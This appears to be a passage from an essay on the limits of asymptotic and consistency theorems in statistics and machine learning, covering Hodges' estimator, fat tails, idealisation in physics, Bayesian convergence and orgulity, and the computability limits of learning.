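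Another approach is to count the errors that a consistent method makes. Strong consistency guarantees that the estimate is off by more than ε at only finitely many sample sizes, but it doesn't specify how many. *On the errors committed by sequences of estimator functionals* (2026) studies the number of these errors and the sample size at which the last one occurs. Both typically grow as 1/ε². For a sample mean with unit variance and ε = 0.01, the average number of errors is about 10,000. The last error comes after about 13,000 observations in half of all cases, and after about 50,000 in one case in 20.

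Some limit theorems can't be turned into rates. Certain classification methods are universally consistent, meaning their error approaches the best possible for every distribution. Luc Devroye proved in 1982 that no such method has a universal rate. For any rate, however slow, there is a distribution on which perfect classification is possible but the method's error shrinks more slowly. A rate therefore requires assumptions about the data, so a theorem without them can't be shorthand for a rate.

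A limit result can also mislead when it holds for each possible true value separately but not for all of them at once. In 1951 Joseph Hodges constructed an estimator that returns the sample mean of n observations unless that mean is within n^(−1/4) of zero, in which case it returns zero. In the limit, it is as good as the sample mean for every true value and far better if the true value is zero. With 10,000 observations of unit variance, the cutoff is 0.1. If the true mean is 0.05, the estimator almost always returns zero, and its squared error is 25 times that of the sample mean. With 100 million observations, the cutoff is 0.01, and a true mean of 0.005 makes its squared error 2,500 times as large as the sample mean's. The problem eventually disappears for any fixed true mean other than zero, but the worst-case error relative to the sample mean's increases as the data grow. *The Puzzle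 of Asymptotic Argument* (Clifton, 2019) treats estimators like this as a warning about asymptotic reasoning.

The tails of a distribution often converge last, which matters when the concern is rare disasters. According to Nassim Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), when n variables with finite variance but frequent extreme values are added, the distribution of the sum becomes normal only within about √(ln n) standard deviations of its centre. This is 2.6 standard deviations for a thousand terms and 3.7 for a million. The sum of 1,000 draws from Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom lands more than ten standard deviations above its mean about seven times in a million, while the normal approximation gives a chance of less than one in 10^23.

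*On the Role of Fisher Information, Variance and Asymptotics in Statistical Inference* (2026) argues that statisticians can use limits to approximate the shape of a distribution when they can't calculate the exact one, but should judge a method by quantities that are exact at their actual sample size.

### Explaining by leaving out detail

Clifton suggests thinking of an asymptotic framework as a model that leaves out some detail of the real problem. Physicists routinely use limits this way. In a finite collection of particles, every quantity changes smoothly with temperature, so a perfectly sharp phase transition requires infinitely many particles. Robert Batterman argued in *The Devil in the Details* (2002) that such limits are essential to some explanations. For example, as a fluid approaches its critical point, the difference in density between liquid and vapour shrinks as roughly the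 0.33 power of the difference between the fluid's temperature and the critical temperature. Magnetism in certain magnets fades with the same power. Fluids and magnets have almost nothing in common at the molecular scale, and the limit explains why they share this power by showing that the molecular details don't affect it.

The theory of infinitely wide networks is appealing because, in the limit, a network's kernel no longer depends on the random values its parameters start from. This could explain why wide networks with different random starts learn in much the same way. Width limits also led to a practical method for transferring training settings from small models to large ones, though parts of the theory behind it fail in real networks.

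John Norton, a philosopher of physics, objects that people often confuse approximations with idealisations. An approximation describes the real system inexactly, while an idealisation is a different, usually fictitious system whose properties we then attribute to the real one. A limit can give a good approximation even when the infinite system is misleading or doesn't exist.

One of his examples is an ellipsoid with a circular cross-section of radius 1 that gets longer and longer. The ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36. The shape approaches an infinite cylinder, whose ratio is 2. Someone who studied the cylinder to learn about very long ellipsoids would get the ratio wrong by about 15%, and making the ellipsoids longer wouldn't remove the error.

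A similar case in statistics is the number of heads in n coin tosses, minus the expected number, divided by the estimated standard deviation. As n grows, the distribution of this ratio approaches a normal distribution with variance 1. But at every n, all the tosses can come out the same, which makes the estimated standard deviation zero and the ratio infinite, so its variance is never finite. With 100 tosses of a fair coin, the chance that all come out the same is about 10^−30. The normal curve is therefore an excellent approximation for most purposes, but its variance does not approximate the variance of the ratio at any n.

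For such cases, John Earman proposed the rule that an effect isn't physically real if it disappears when we remove the idealisation. Applied strictly, the rule seems to imply that water never boils, since a kettle holds finitely many molecules. Jeremy Butterfield answers that the important behaviour appears before the limit. With 10^25 molecules, the change is smooth but so steep that no instrument could distinguish it from a sharp one.

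Earman's rule is useful for neural networks if we apply it to behaviour rather than to mathematical objects. Hidden features stay completely frozen only in the kernel limit, so the limit can't show that real networks can't learn features. But a very wide network with the matching scale and learning rate changes its features very little, and researchers can measure how much. The opposite happens in singular learning theory. If a valley's floor slopes very slightly, treating it as flat describes a learner with a modest amount of data better than the correct limit does.

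### Bayesians who are certain of success

Joseph Doob proved in 1949 that, under mild conditions, a Bayesian's posterior converges to the truth with probability 1. That probability comes from the Bayesian's own prior, so the theorem shows only that Bayesians must be certain their posteriors will converge to the truth. This weakens the defense of priors that some philosophers base on such theorems, which is that arbitrary priors are acceptable because the data should eventually correct any reasonable starting point.

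Belot (2013) argues in *Bayesian Orgulity* that this makes a kind of arrogance compulsory. ("Orgulity" is an old word for pride.) For an ordinary coin, confidence in convergence is justified. David Freedman showed in 1963 that if a process has finitely many possible outcomes, any prior that gives some weight to every region of possible chances converges to the true chances, whatever they are.

The result fails if there are infinitely many possible outcomes. For some priors that give weight to every region, the posterior then concentrates on the wrong answer. In a topological sense of "most", most priors fail for most truths, although some special priors always succeed. This case is relevant to language because a document can be any finite string, and there are infinitely many of those. The guardrail theorem for Scientist AI avoids the problem by assuming that the true theory is on a countable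 list and has positive prior probability.

In Belot's main example, which is harder still, a Bayesian sees an infinite sequence of zeros and ones digit by digit and must judge whether it eventually becomes constant. Suppose the prior puts half its weight on a fair coin and half on a list of all the eventually constant sequences, with 90% of that half on the first sequence, 9% on the second, and so on. An adversary can keep this Bayesian undecided forever. The adversary first follows one sequence on the list. The coin's weight halves with each digit, so the Bayesian comes to favour "eventually constant". The adversary then keeps choosing the digit that contradicts the most probable remaining sequence. Each such digit cuts the list's weight to a tenth or less but only halves the coin's, so the Bayesian soon changes its mind, and the adversary repeats the process.

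Belot shows that a prior fails on most sequences if no finite amount of data can permanently settle its answer. "Most" here means that the sequences on which it succeeds form a topologically small set. A set is topologically small if, when two players take turns adding digits to a sequence, the second player can always force the finished sequence out of the set. The second player can make the Bayesian's answer change on every turn, so the set of sequences on which the answer settles is small. Methods that aren't Bayesian have the same difficulty, but someone who uses one can admit that it might fail, while a Bayesian must give failure a probability of zero.

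However, a topologically small set can still have probability 1, and *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity* explains that the charge of arrogance relies on this difference between the two notions of size. The second player can also add long runs of heads and then of tails, so that the frequency of heads never settles. The sequences in which it settles at one half are therefore topologically small, even though a fair coin produces one of them with probability 1. Nobody thinks it arrogant to expect a fair coin to land heads about half the time. Belot's argument is strongest when we have no grounds for any particular probability, or when something is actively choosing the data. In *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, he extends it to calibration. If it snows exactly when a forecaster gives snow a chance below 50%, the forecasts are badly calibrated, even though a Bayesian forecaster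 is certain in advance that they will be well calibrated.

Adam Elga offers a different reply in *Bayesian Humility* (2016). The convergence theorems require countable additivity, the rule that for an infinite list of mutually exclusive events, the probability that one of them occurs is the sum of their probabilities. This rule forbids a lottery over all the whole numbers in which every number has the same chance. A Bayesian who rejects the rule may doubt that they will converge. But *Deceptive Credences* (2020) examines cases in which the probabilities of such a learner approach certainty in a falsehood, and the learner can't distinguish this from becoming certain of a truth.

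How often the problem arises depends on the question. In *Pride and Probability* (2024), Francesca Zaffora Blando identifies the questions for which Bayesians converge on a topologically large set of sequences. An easy example is whether the digit 1 ever appears, because most sequences, in Belot's sense, contain a 1, and seeing it answers the question.

Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025), in *Bayesian Convergence for Computably Bounded Agents*, consider reasoners whose probabilities a computer could calculate. They use the theory of algorithmic randomness, in which a sequence is random, relative to a probability distribution, if it passes every statistical test of a kind that a program could carry out. They had proved earlier that the sequences on which such reasoners are guaranteed to converge are exactly the random ones. The reasoners therefore fail only on data that look abnormal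 by their own standards, in a way that a program could in principle detect. This makes the certainty of success much less mysterious. But randomness here is relative to the reasoner's prior, so the result gives no protection if the prior is badly wrong about the world.

### Ideal machines and real ones

If reasoners are restricted to what a computer can calculate, none of them can learn every sequence that a program can generate, as Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1963. For any program that predicts the next digit of a sequence, another program can generate a sequence by always choosing the digit that the predictor considers less likely. The predictor never does better than chance on that sequence. Tom Sterkenburg, a philosopher of machine learning, concludes that a universal learning machine is impossible. Putnam's argument doesn't apply to an ideal Bayesian who considers every possible program,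 but only because no computer could carry out the calculations. Real systems can at best approximate a limit predictor of that kind.

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI*, argue that if an ideal machine can't learn a probability exactly, a real machine can't approximate it either. Their ideal machine is an ordinary computer with unlimited time and memory. They count a probability as learned only if the machine's estimates converge to the true value and the machine can prove, from its data, that they will. They suggest that language models may succeed because language is a domain where exact learning is possible.

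The proof is by contradiction. Suppose real machines could produce estimates, each with a proof that it is within 1/2 of the truth, within 1/4, within 1/8 and so on. An ideal machine could then search through all possible proofs, find one for each level of accuracy, and run the corresponding estimator, which would amount to learning the probability exactly. So if exact learning is impossible, there must be some margin, δ₀, below which no real machine can prove its estimate accurate.

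This claim is correct but much weaker than it sounds. Kim and Kang define "approximate" as being provably within a margin, so a machine that is always very close to the truth doesn't count unless its closeness can be proved. Nobody has proved how close any language model is to the distribution behind its corpus, yet people find the models useful.

The theorem also puts no lower limit on δ₀. Suppose a physical theory shows that a probability lies between 0.49 and 0.51, and no data could ever narrow the range. No ideal machine could learn the probability exactly, but a real machine can output 0.50 and prove that it is off by no more than 0.01. For most purposes that is a good approximation. If δ₀ were 10^−100, being unable to learn the exact value would make no practical difference.

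Kim and Kang's example of a learnable domain is a finite "ideal corpus" of everything that people have said or written up to some date. They define a sentence's true probability as its frequency in this corpus, which a machine with the whole corpus can find by counting. This counting is unrestricted maximum likelihood estimation, and it gives probability zero to any sentence that nobody had used by that date. Kim and Kang acknowledge that this can't be right and leave new sentences as an open problem. The omission is serious for language models because they are mostly meant to handle new strings.

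They also argue that using standard learning theory to learn probabilities is circular. Its guarantees assume that examples come independently from one distribution, which no finite record can prove. In their view, this assumption already contains part of what the machine was supposed to learn.

The assumption is unproven, but it doesn't determine the answer in advance. Someone can assume that a coin's tosses are independent and have a constant chance of heads without assuming what that chance is. That person still needs the tosses to learn whether it is near 30% or 70%. After 10,000 tosses, Hoeffding's inequality puts the observed frequency within 1.4 percentage points of the true chance with 95% confidence.

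Sterkenburg and Peter Grünwald defended a similar position in a 2021 discussion of the no-free-lunch theorems, which state that no learning method beats any other when averaged over all possible worlds. They argue that most machine learning methods take a model as an input, meaning a set of hypotheses that the user considers worth trying. Learning theory can then justify a method relative to the model by showing that the method will do almost as well as the best hypothesis in the set. The choice of model needs its own support from evidence or background knowledge.

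For the coin, some of that support is easy to get by comparing the first 5,000 tosses with the second 5,000. If the chance of heads is constant and near one half, the two frequencies of heads should differ by more than two percentage points only about 5% of the time. A larger difference would be a reason to doubt the model, while a small one would be evidence that the coin has been stable so far, although it couldn't prove that the next toss will follow the same rule.
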